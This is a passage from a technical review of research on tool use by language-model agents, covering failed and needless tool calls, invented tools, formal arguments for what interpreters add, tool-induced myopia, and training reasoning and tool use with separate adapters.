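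The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker when a tool call returns an error message. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, counted failed calls while Qwen3-8B attempted AIME problems with a Python interpreter. Runs that ended in a correct answer averaged 2.0 failed calls, and runs that ended in a wrong one averaged 14.6. Hard problems probably cause both errors and wrong answers, so the gap alone doesn't show that failed calls do harm. But when the model fixed an error, it usually did so within a few turns. If it hadn't fixed the error by then, it tended to stay stuck, however many turns it had left.

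Their remedy is a program that runs outside the model and needs no training. Once the model has fixed an error, the program deletes the failed attempts from the context. If the model hasn't fixed the error after two further turns, the program deletes the whole episode and has the model write a new call. After two such restarts in a row, it tells the model to carry on without tools for a while. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and the average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. An agent that noticed by itself that it was stuck would have gained less. More thinking may not help an agent notice, because in the CCTU analysis some models became more confident in their first wrong solution as they reasoned and then ignored the feedback.

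Finally, the agent must decide when it has enough information to answer. When Żywot and colleagues enabled reasoning in an 8B orchestrator, its tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, while its GAIA score rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. Reasoning seems to have replaced calls that contributed little.

### Too few calls and too many

Training can push agents towards too few tool calls or too many. Kang and colleagues found too few in models that already reason at length. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which handles images as well as text, and gave it Python, web search and a tool for zooming in on images. The model made eight attempts at each question, and only 20 to 35% of attempts during training used a tool. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried tools, every attempt with a tool failed, compared with about 25% for attempts without tools.

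That comparison probably makes tools look worse than they are. Suppose two of eight attempts use a tool, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success. Both tool attempts will fail 25% of the time, but the other six will all fail less than 2% of the time. The model may also use tools more often on harder questions.

Whatever the cause, failed attempts affect what the model learns. The training method, GRPO, rewards an attempt for scoring above the average of its group of eight. If all eight fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. If only attempts without tools succeed, the model learns to avoid tools. Kang and colleagues address this by returning to a failed attempt, keeping the reasoning up to the tool call and sampling new calls from there. If one of them leads to a correct answer, training credits both the new call and the reasoning before it.

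For the 8B model, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 62.3%. On the four benchmarks used to compare remedies, resampling scored 53.9%, ordinary training 51.9%, and ordinary training with twice as many attempts 52.4%. Rewarding the model for each tool call lowered the score to 50.8%, and penalizing it for each call lowered the score to 46.0%. The gains were largest on tasks that require close inspection of an image and smallest on mathematical reasoning, as one would expect if the tool calls had been the weak point.

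Yu and colleagues found a more extreme case of under-use. They started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained to produce long chains of thought. Its tool calls on mathematics problems fell to almost zero, even though the reward included a small bonus for each call. Training the model first on complete examples of tool use fixed the problem, but the model ended up no better than one without the earlier reasoning training.

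The opposite problem is making needless tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model used tools even for trivial questions after reinforcement learning with tools. Ordinary training does little to discourage this, because a correct answer earns the same reward with or without the call. It also produces few attempts without tools, so the model has few chances to learn that it can answer correctly without them.

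Chen and colleagues therefore block tools in at least two of every 16 attempts and reduce the reward for extra calls, mainly on easy questions. The adjusted reward is

$$\tilde{R}_i = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}\right] R_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the original reward, $d$ is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, $c_i$ is the number of calls in attempt $i$, and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct attempt. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 1$, a correct attempt that makes two more calls than $c_{\min}$ keeps 35% of its reward if four attempts failed and 89% if 14 failed. The model is therefore penalized less for exploring with tools when a question is hard.

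With Qwen2.5-7B, this method reduced calls on four sets of look-up questions from an average of 2.87 to 2.08, compared with ordinary training. The answers also improved, from 46.8 to 51.6 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the number of calls hardly changed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the trained agent still made 1.01 calls per problem, although the untrained model had solved 90.2% of them without tools. The method evidently reduced excessive searching but had little effect on needless use of Python. Some of the improvement in accuracy also came from another component, which gives extra weight to less confident steps in correct attempts.

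*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking models to reason about whether they need a tool, using tasks that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible without tools. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When told to use tools sparingly, models that reasoned first avoided some needless calls on easy tasks with a smaller loss of accuracy, but they also skipped calls that hard tasks needed. Reasoning first almost completely broke tool use in the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it was going to call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

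Yet before the models wrote anything, their internal activations already contained information about whether they needed a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations, recorded just after a model had read the task. Given one task that the model could solve alone and one that it couldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When they used the classifier to begin each response with a sentence stating whether the model needed a tool, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7%. Written reasoning was therefore neither necessary nor very reliable for deciding whether to use a tool.

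### Calls to tools that don't exist

Yin and colleagues also tested what happens when the model should not call a tool. They wrote requests for 296 tools, then gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. With no tool available, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented one in 34.8% of cases. The rate rose to 41.4% after training with direct calls and to 90.2% after training with reasoning before each call. Adding the reasoning step therefore raised the reward from 0.28 to 0.45 but more than doubled the rate of invented tools.

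Training on mathematics problems with no tools in them also raised the rate, so over-practice with tools can't be the whole explanation. The model could still follow instructions, and its scores on two tests of that skill fell by less than three points. The effect was smaller when Yin and colleagues only switched on thinking in Qwen3. With no tool available, the 8B model's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, and the 32B model's from 5.1% to 8.8%. With an irrelevant tool, the 8B model's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, but reasoning models in that test were prompted to think and then call a function, which may have encouraged some of the errors.

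The results show that good performance on solvable tasks can hide the problem, but they don't measure how often an agent would invent tools in ordinary work, because the models were small and every request in the test was impossible. An explicit instruction to use only the tools provided barely lowered the rate of invented tool use, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of nearly half the gain from training with reasoning.

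## What do tools let a model do that longer reasoning does not?

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue that tools let a model reach some solutions that a text-only model cannot. A model that reasons well might not need a tool to multiply two matrices or check a thousand cases, since it could write everything out given enough tokens. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model interleaves tool calls and their results with its own text. Lin and Xu study this with a Python interpreter on competition mathematics, and they offer two proofs and a set of experiments.

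### What training on text can reach

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model, given problem $x$, writes the complete solution text $y$, which Lin and Xu call a trajectory. The model's support is the set of all trajectories it has any chance of writing:

$$\operatorname{supp}(q) = \{\,y : q(y \mid x) > 0\,\}.$$

The argument starts from a theorem by Wu and colleagues about reinforcement learning with checkable answers. If $q$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model after, then $\operatorname{supp}(\pi) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(q)$, which means the trained model cannot produce any output that had zero probability before training. This is because training can only reward attempts that the model makes. Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash".

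Taken literally, the theorem rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Empirical support is the more useful notion. It keeps only trajectories above some threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(q) = \{\,y : q(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\,\}.$$

A solution that the model would write once in a trillion attempts is outside its empirical support for any sensible threshold. Lin and Xu's training takes eight attempts at a problem at a time, so such a solution would almost certainly never earn a reward. However, rewards for easier problems can make the steps of a rare solution more likely, which may raise its probability above the threshold.

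### An output that reasoning cannot compute

The proof that tools extend empirical support uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box. For each new input, the oracle returns a string of $m$ bits chosen at random, and it returns the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's output for $x$. A model with access to the oracle calls it and copies the result, while a model without access has to guess one string out of $2^m$. If $y^*$ is a correct solution containing that output, and both systems use the same language model, then

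$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}.$$

If the model with the oracle writes this solution half the time and $m$ is 20, the model without the oracle succeeds about once in two million attempts. That probability falls below any threshold if $m$ is large enough.

The algebra is correct, but the proof depends entirely on the oracle, whose outputs follow no rule and so can't be worked out by reasoning. Python's outputs, by contrast, follow from the code by fixed steps that a model could in principle write out. Lin and Xu give the hash function SHA-256 as a real-world counterpart to the oracle, yet a patient person can compute SHA-256 with pencil and paper. The proof establishes that a model can't reliably guess something it has no means of working out. That fits a search engine much better than an interpreter, and Lin and Xu do extend the argument to search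 in an appendix. Birch's footnote, in the revenue example that opened this report, is also something a model has no means of working out.

The proof also requires that adding the tool doesn't cause the model to lose solutions it could already find. Lin and Xu point out that a model can always decline to call the tool. But having a tool in its prompt or training will shift some probability from text solutions to tool calls, and some solutions that the model used to find may then drop below the threshold.

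### Ten million cases in a few dozen tokens

The argument that tools save tokens is a more accurate account of what an interpreter does. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. A model can write this in code as a loop of a few dozen tokens, and the loop gets hardly any longer if the limit rises to a billion. In prose, the model has to write out each check, which takes 100 million tokens at ten tokens per check.

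To make this precise, Lin and Xu group trajectories by strategy. Two trajectories belong to the same strategy $[y]$ if they carry out the same core algorithm, whether in code or in words. A strategy is in the feasible support of a model $M$ under a token budget $B$ if the model can write at least one version of it within the budget:

$$[y] \in \operatorname{supp}_B(M) \iff \exists\, y' \in [y]:\; M(y' \mid x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \operatorname{cost}(y') \le B.$$

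The token count includes the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. As the problem grows, carrying out the strategy in prose takes more tokens, while doing so in code takes barely any more. For any token limit, there is therefore a problem size beyond which only the model with the tool can carry out the strategy.

This is a good argument about large problems, but a competition problem has a fixed size, and a written solution may well fit the budget. Lin and Xu's definition also counts strategies rather than answers. No model can add the numbers from one to ten million one by one in prose, so by their definition a text-only model lacks the looping strategy, even though it can get the answer, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line from the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Another of their examples is a system of a thousand equations, which Python solves with one library call.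 If the million coefficients are in the prompt, they use up either model's budget before it writes anything.

Neither proof shows whether a model will use its tool well. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.9% without a tool on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 18.0% with a Python tool it had not learned to use. After reinforcement learning with the tool, it scored 86.0%. There is no version with the same training and no tool, so the 86.0% may partly reflect mathematics the model learned during training. That caveat does not apply to the 18.0%, where the model could in principle carry out more strategies than it could without the tool, yet solved about a third as many problems.

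### Writing code and running it

A code interpreter might help because code is a better medium for reasoning than prose, or because a machine carries out the steps. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations separately. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were given 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting, arithmetic and graph problems. The models got 17.21% right when they reasoned in prose, and 17.37% when they wrote a Python program and traced through it themselves. When Python ran the same programs, the score was 48.84%.

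In 33.08% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and having the model trace it did not. The reverse happened in only 1.61%, so tracing rarely had an advantage over running. Writing code therefore had almost no benefit unless it was executed. These results come from fairly small models on tasks extremely well suited to Python.

Frontier models show the same pattern once a problem is long enough. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), models had to work out a hidden logical rule made of many terms. Each term covers three of twelve bits in a row of data and contributes a 1 if all three are 1. Other bits in the row switch individual terms on or off, and the row's label records whether the total is odd or even. The prompt gives the model the terms found so far and 32 labelled rows, which is all the information it needs to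 name the three bits in the next term. To do this, the model has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each label, remove that contribution, and find the three bits that explain what remains. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

Koplow and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with these numbers of correct answers:

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, no tools | Opus, running code |
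|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

This is a much better test than a random oracle, because careful reasoning could find the answer. It also suggests that tools help in a way neither proof covers, because Python doesn't make the occasional mistakes a model can make in a long calculation. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in any row, the model has to evaluate roughly 2,000 terms, which is far fewer than ten million. But a model that got each term right 99.9% of the time would get all 2,000 right only about 14% of the time.

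Seeing a working program is not enough either if the model cannot run code. Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen3 thinking models solve one step with code, then left the successful program in the context but turned off execution for the next step. Neither model scored above 0.4%, even with three chances to revise.

### Many attempts with and without Python

Lin and Xu's main experiment uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If the tool only raised the chance of finding solutions that text reasoning can already reach, a text-only model should catch up given enough attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to use Python, and compared it with the original model reasoning in text. They tested both on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 30 problems each, and on Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest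 problems in a larger collection that a program can grade reliably.

| Solved (%), text only / with Python | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 63.3 / 78.3 | 51.8 / 68.4 | 35.9 / 51.3 |
| 16 attempts | 83.1 / 90.2 | 76.1 / 91.2 | 55.7 / 72.3 |
| 256 attempts | 90.0 / 96.7 | 86.7 / 96.7 | 68.4 / 82.0 |

The text-only model never caught up with the model that had Python. On Omni-MATH-512, it needed 256 attempts to do about as well as the model with Python did in eight. With 256 attempts each, 15.4% of the 512 problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The AIME results are weaker evidence because the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

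I would trust the direction of this result more than its size, if only because the two models differ in more than the tool.

Out of 512 problems, the model with Python gained 79 and lost nine, but it had been trained with reinforcement learning and the text-only model had not, so some of the gains may come from the training. Lin and Xu respond that reinforcement learning in text tends to improve a model's first attempt without increasing how many problems it can solve over many attempts. That is plausible, but they also trained a text-only version and could have included it in the comparison. Attempts were also limited to 16,384 tokens, which is more restrictive for a model that writes out its calculations, so the experiment can't show what a longer text budget would have achieved.

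With tools, a model can solve more problems over several attempts but get fewer of those attempts right. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports on the model Kimi in OpenCode, a coding harness, with four attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems. With tools, 104 of the 120 attempts were correct, and Kimi solved every problem at least once. Without the tools and their accompanying instructions, 116 attempts were correct, but Kimi solved fewer problems. The tools might therefore be preferable for someone who can run several attempts and check the answers, but a single attempt is more likely to succeed without them.

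### Thinking with code

In Lin and Xu's tests, Python helped even with problems that weren't mostly calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the "algorithmic friendliness" of each Omni-MATH-512 problem from 1 to 5. A 5 means that a textbook algorithm solves the problem almost directly, a 3 that an algorithm works only after a real mathematical insight, and a 1 that computation can't solve it. Most problems fell in the middle. Python helped most on the problems rated highest, but even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was about nine points ahead of the model without it after 256 attempts.

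Lin and Xu conclude that the interpreter does more than calculate. However, the untrained baseline matters most on problems where code helps little, because a nine-point gap there could easily be an effect of the training.

Lin and Xu's examples of how the model uses code are more persuasive. They find three patterns. In the simplest, the model uses code for a laborious calculation, such as finding the coordinates in a geometry problem. In another, the model first reasons about the problem to put it in a form that a program can handle. One such problem was to count the pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, for which a polygon with $m$ sides of one length and $n$ of another fits in a certain circle. The model turned the geometry into an equation and used Python to look for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. Its answer, 940, was correct.

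The remaining pattern is exploration. In one example, the model had to find the largest constant that satisfies a condition on the roots of two cubic polynomials. It got $\sqrt{3}$ from a simple case, tried other cases numerically and then wrote a proof.

Both solutions are flawed. The polygon program looks for a change of sign between the end points, which proves that a solution exists, but it would miss a curve that crosses zero twice between them. That never happens in this problem, though the program doesn't check. The proof about the cubics is wrong because it treats a term as positive that is negative in the model's own first example, although $\sqrt{3}$ is the right answer.

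Earlier and more frequent use of code did not help much. Lin and Xu trained another version with an incentive to call Python early. It first called Python at about token 1,000 instead of 4,000 and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 hardly changed. Some calls probably add little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python to confirm what it had already worked out.

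### Frontier models on expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Even at maximum reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scores 17.3 points higher with tools (60.0%) than without them (42.7%), according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which collects published scores.

Claude Mythos Preview gained less from tools, rising from 56.8% to 64.7%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. Its tools included web search and code execution. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the benchmark and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers. With tools, the model could also work through up to three million tokens by condensing its context every 50,000 tokens, so part of the gain may come from a larger token budget. Search probably matters at least as much as Python on questions like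 these, because reasoning can't produce an obscure fact that the model never learned.

### Right answers with less of an argument

The gaps in Lin and Xu's examples may be part of a wider problem. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes "tool-induced myopia", in which a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For instance, when asked for a minimum, a model with Python searches numerically and reports the smallest value it finds, while the same model without Python derives the answer.

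The study tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 compared solutions produced with and without Python and chose the one with fewer reasoning errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. Both measures cover only solutions with correct final answers.

| Without / with Python | Correct answers (%) | Reference steps missing (%) | Judge's preference (%) |
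|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 56.0 / 44.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 49.0 / 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 41.3 / 58.6 |
| Average of seven models | 37.8 / 43.3 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 52.4 / 47.6 |

On average, the answers got better and the reasoning somewhat worse. The decline in reasoning is small and less consistent than Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest. The judge preferred the solutions with Python for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy rose most. Missing steps are also hard to interpret, because a model that solves more problems has probably solved some harder ones, where steps are easier to miss. Difficulty may also explain their finding that reasoning gets worse as the number of tool calls rises, since hard problems require more tool calls and more reasoning.

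A reading of 70 solutions that the measures had marked as suspicious found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them, which partly supports the measures. When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred its solutions to the ordinary ones with Python 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it had scored without Python. These results matter more for tasks that ask for a proof, where the derivation is the answer, than for tasks that ask for a number, where the user may not miss the derivation.

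Tools can also lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise have got right. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReVision*, tested Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 questions about images, with and without search and Python. Tools raised overall accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%, but the model got 9.7% of the questions right without tools and wrong with them. Some of those reversals would happen between any two runs of the same model. But with tools, the model also wrote 60 to 90% fewer reasoning tokens per turn, depending on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues describe one case in which retrieved evidence led the model to abandon a correct answer based on the image.

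The proposed remedy is an optional action that makes a fresh call to the same model, without tools, to look at the image again and weigh it against the evidence so far. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, with only about 5% more reasoning tokens than ordinary tool use. Telling the model to think more before acting made little difference on one benchmark and lowered the score on two others. Part of the benefit came from giving the model a chance to pause and reassess. On a benchmark of simple factual questions about images, the new action raised the score from 65.6% to 73.1%, and a version that returned only a placeholder still raised it to 71.0%.

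## Does training reasoning and tool use together help or hurt?

Developers usually train a model to reason and use tools in the same reinforcement learning run. The model receives a single reward based on its final answer, and every token it wrote, whether in its reasoning or in a search query, helps update the same parameters. Training both skills together could help the model learn to write queries that suit its reasoning, but it could also hurt if changes that improve the queries make the reasoning worse.

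Li and colleagues argue that training reasoning and tool use together hurts. Their main experiment follows Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents. Small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answer factual questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model reasons, sends a query and reads the top three passages, up to four times. It earns a reward if its final answer exactly matches the reference.

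### Six versions of one model

To separate the effects, Li and colleagues needed models that had trained in only one of the two abilities. They made them by masking part of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[A(\tau)\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $c_t$ is a token in an attempt $\tau$, and $A(\tau)$ measures how well the attempt did compared with others at the same question. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the model learns from the token and 0 if it doesn't. Joint training uses every token, tool training uses only the search queries, and reasoning training uses only the rest. The model writes both kinds of text in all three cases.

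Their method, Capability Effect Attribution, compares these three trained models with the base model and two hybrids, in which different models write the reasoning and the queries. Each version answers every question 50 times. The method takes the log-odds $z$ of each version's success rate on a question and splits them into six effects:

| Version | Writes the reasoning | Writes the queries | Log-odds |
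|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Base | $\lambda_1$ |
| Tool-trained | Tool-trained | Tool-trained | $\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_{12}$ |
| Reasoning-trained | Reasoning-trained | Reasoning-trained | $\lambda_1+\lambda_3+\lambda_{13}$ |
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | Jointly trained | $\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\lambda_{12}+\lambda_{13}+\lambda_{23}$ |
| Tool hybrid | Base | Tool-trained | $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ |
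| Reasoning hybrid | Reasoning-trained | Base | $\lambda_1+\lambda_3$ |

Six equations with six unknowns have a unique solution for each question. The interaction between the two kinds of training is

$$\lambda_{23} = z_{\text{joint}} - z_{\text{tool}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} + z_{\text{base}}.$$

This is the usual interaction formula in log-odds, and it does not use the hybrids. "Off" here means untrained rather than unable, since the base model can already reason and search to some extent. The coefficient therefore measures whether the two kinds of training reinforce each other, not whether thinking makes a search more useful.

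### What a negative coefficient means

The coefficient was negative for most questions in every combination of model and benchmark. The negative values were concentrated on questions that the models often got right and could solve with either kind of training alone. The coefficient tended to be positive on questions that needed both abilities, where accuracy was low.

Joint training can work best even when $\lambda_{23}$ is negative, so "interference" does not necessarily mean that joint training made the model worse. The invented agent Y, for example, did best with both planning and search despite their negative interaction.

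Using log-odds doesn't remove the ceiling effect either. Suppose the base model answers 25 of 50 questions correctly and all three trained models answer all 50 correctly. Perfect scores have infinite log-odds, so the counts need adjusting. A common adjustment, adding half an answer to both the right and the wrong count, gives a $\lambda_{23}$ of about −4.6, even though joint training did no harm.

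If the two kinds of training overlap, as compiler feedback and search did in the Lean experiment, we would expect negative values on easy questions. A positive value means that joint training did better than the separate effects predict, yet Li and colleagues suggest that the questions with positive values remain hard because the abilities interfere.

The coefficients are also noisy. With 50 answers and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.28 for each log-odds and 0.57 for $\lambda_{23}$. That is enough to flip the coefficient's sign for many individual questions, but it wouldn't by itself make most coefficients negative.

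The hybrids do affect $\lambda_{12}$ and $\lambda_{13}$, which were mostly positive. According to the table, $\lambda_{12}$ is the log-odds of the tool-trained model minus those of the tool hybrid. The tool-trained model writes the queries in both, but in the hybrid the base model does the reasoning. A positive $\lambda_{12}$ therefore suggests that training on queries alone also improved the reasoning, or at least made it fit the queries better. Likewise, a positive $\lambda_{13}$ suggests that training on reasoning improved the queries. Together, these values seem to show that training either ability helps the other, though Li and colleagues read them only as a sign that each ability improves the base model.

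### Gradients at right angles

To explain the negative coefficient, Li and colleagues looked at gradients, the directions in which training would move the parameters. They sampled 16 attempts per question and calculated separate gradients for the reasoning tokens and the query tokens. Gradients of the same type pointed in similar directions across attempts, while reasoning and query gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. They conclude that combining the two types produces a compromise that is bad for both abilities.

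That doesn't follow from the angle. Let $J_r$ and $J_a$ be the parts of the training objective that come from reasoning and query tokens, with gradients $g_r$ and $g_a$. After a small step of size $\eta$ along their sum,

$$J_r(\theta + \eta(g_r+g_a)) \approx J_r(\theta) + \eta\lVert g_r\rVert^2 + \eta\, g_r\cdot g_a.$$

If the gradients are orthogonal, the last term is zero, and the reasoning and query objectives each improve as much as they would from a step along their own gradient alone. Combining the gradients slows progress only if the total step length is limited. With gradients of equal size, each objective would then make 71% of the progress it could have made alone, and extra steps could make up the difference.

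To first order, the two objectives conflict only if $g_r \cdot g_a$ is negative, meaning that a step that improves one worsens the other. Larger steps can also cause harm through curvature, which the first-order approximation leaves out. A direct test would be to update the model on queries alone, check whether its reasoning over a fixed set of passages gets worse, and repeat this at several points in training.

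Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, did find negative products when they trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and chat together. Even with 90% mathematics in the mixture, the 7B model did worse at mathematics than one trained on nothing else. Their remedy removes the part of each gradient that points against the other, module by module:

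$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j \quad \text{if } g_i\cdot g_j < 0.$$

This raised average scores across mathematics, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, compared with ordinary mixed training. If the gradients are orthogonal, the formula removes nothing.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, draw the opposite conclusion from near-orthogonality. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code, without tools. The parameter changes from reinforcement learning were almost orthogonal across tasks, and they argue that this is why one model can learn all four. Reinforcement learning on the tasks in sequence raised the smaller model's logic score from 31% to 43%, whereas supervised training in stages, in which the model imitates given solutions, cut it to 9%.

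Zhu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task, then added all the changes together. Although the changes were orthogonal, the combined model improved less than the separate copies. The combined 1.5B model gained 6.6 points on average over the untrained one, compared with 9.3 for the separate copies. For the 7B model, the gains were 3.3 and 6.5 points. A short round of further training, on 5% as many samples as the original, more than made up the difference. So the abilities can interfere with each other even when the changes are orthogonal, but a little joint training may be enough to fix this.

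### An adapter for each ability

Li and colleagues' remedy, Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART), gives each ability its own trainable parameters. It uses low-rank adapters, which leave a model's original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and add a small correction:

$$h' = Wh + BAh.$$

If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter trains only 32,000 numbers, split between a matrix $B$ with 8 columns and a matrix $A$ with 8 rows. DART attaches two such adapters throughout the model, one for reasoning and one for tool calls. The model switches to the tool adapter at the marker that opens a search query, and switches back to the reasoning adapter when the query ends.

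For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this raised the average exact-match score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.336 to 0.399. The gains were smaller for most of the larger models:

| Model | Joint training | DART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.303 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.399 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.416 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.420 | 0.024 |
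| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.443 | 0.464 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base (four benchmarks) | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.017 |

On the four benchmarks used for the 14B model, the gain was 0.067 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.041 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 14B model comes from a newer family, so size may not be the only reason for its smaller gain. Its scores also varied across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.015 on each benchmark.

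Extra parameters don't seem to explain DART's improvement over joint training. A single rank-16 adapter, which has as many trainable parameters as DART's two rank-8 adapters, did about as well as ordinary joint training. A method that blends several adapters for each token scored 0.362 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, between joint training and DART.

These controls don't rule out another explanation. Switching adapters lets the model work differently when it reasons and when it writes a query, which could help even if the gradients never conflict. Training two adapters that switch at arbitrary points, such as every other sentence, could test this. The gradients may also not be fully separated. A query token depends on the model's internal states at earlier reasoning tokens, which the reasoning adapter helped to compute, so part of the query gradient will reach that adapter unless the training code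 blocks it.

DART seems to improve both reasoning and tool use. In one test, Li and colleagues gave the DART model and the jointly trained model identical passages, collected from the jointly trained model's searches. The DART model answered more questions correctly, so better retrieval can't fully explain its advantage. Its own searches were also more likely to return a passage that contained the answer.

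Li and colleagues used two complete models, one for reasoning and one for tool calls, as an upper bound. DART came close to the pair's performance with about an eighth of the training memory, by their estimate. When a 7B coding model wrote SQL queries, DART and the pair of models both averaged 73.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 71.6% for joint training.

Another comparison suggests that reasoning and tool use benefit from being trained at the same time. Li and colleagues switched on one of DART's adapters at a time and used the base model for the rest. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 3B reasoning adapter scored 0.448, against 0.435 for the reasoning hybrid. The tool adapter scored 0.372, against 0.248 for the tool hybrid.

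They take this as confirmation that joint training harms each ability. But the specialists in the hybrids had also learned from only one kind of token, so interference can't explain why the adapters did better. A likelier reason is that each adapter was trained alongside another that was also improving. If so, agents should be trained on reasoning and tool use together, but with separate parameters for each.

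No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment, at this scale or a larger one. Some newer systems do use separate adapters. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes an 8B research agent with one adapter for planning and one for answering. *GURU* (2026) uses two adapters on a 27B model, one to plan actions and the other to turn them into code, though both adapters learn from worked examples instead of by reinforcement learning. Neither system establishes that joint training would have done worse.

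In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (Ge, 2026), the agent itself decides when to switch adapters. It solved four of the hardest problems in two synthetic coding tasks, while an agent that handed work to subagents solved none.

### A second model to read the results

A more drastic way to separate the abilities is to assign them to different models. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea of separating planning from tool use to ReWOO, which predates this research on training. In ReWOO, a planner lists the subtasks in advance and a worker carries them out, so that the system doesn't have to reason again after every result.

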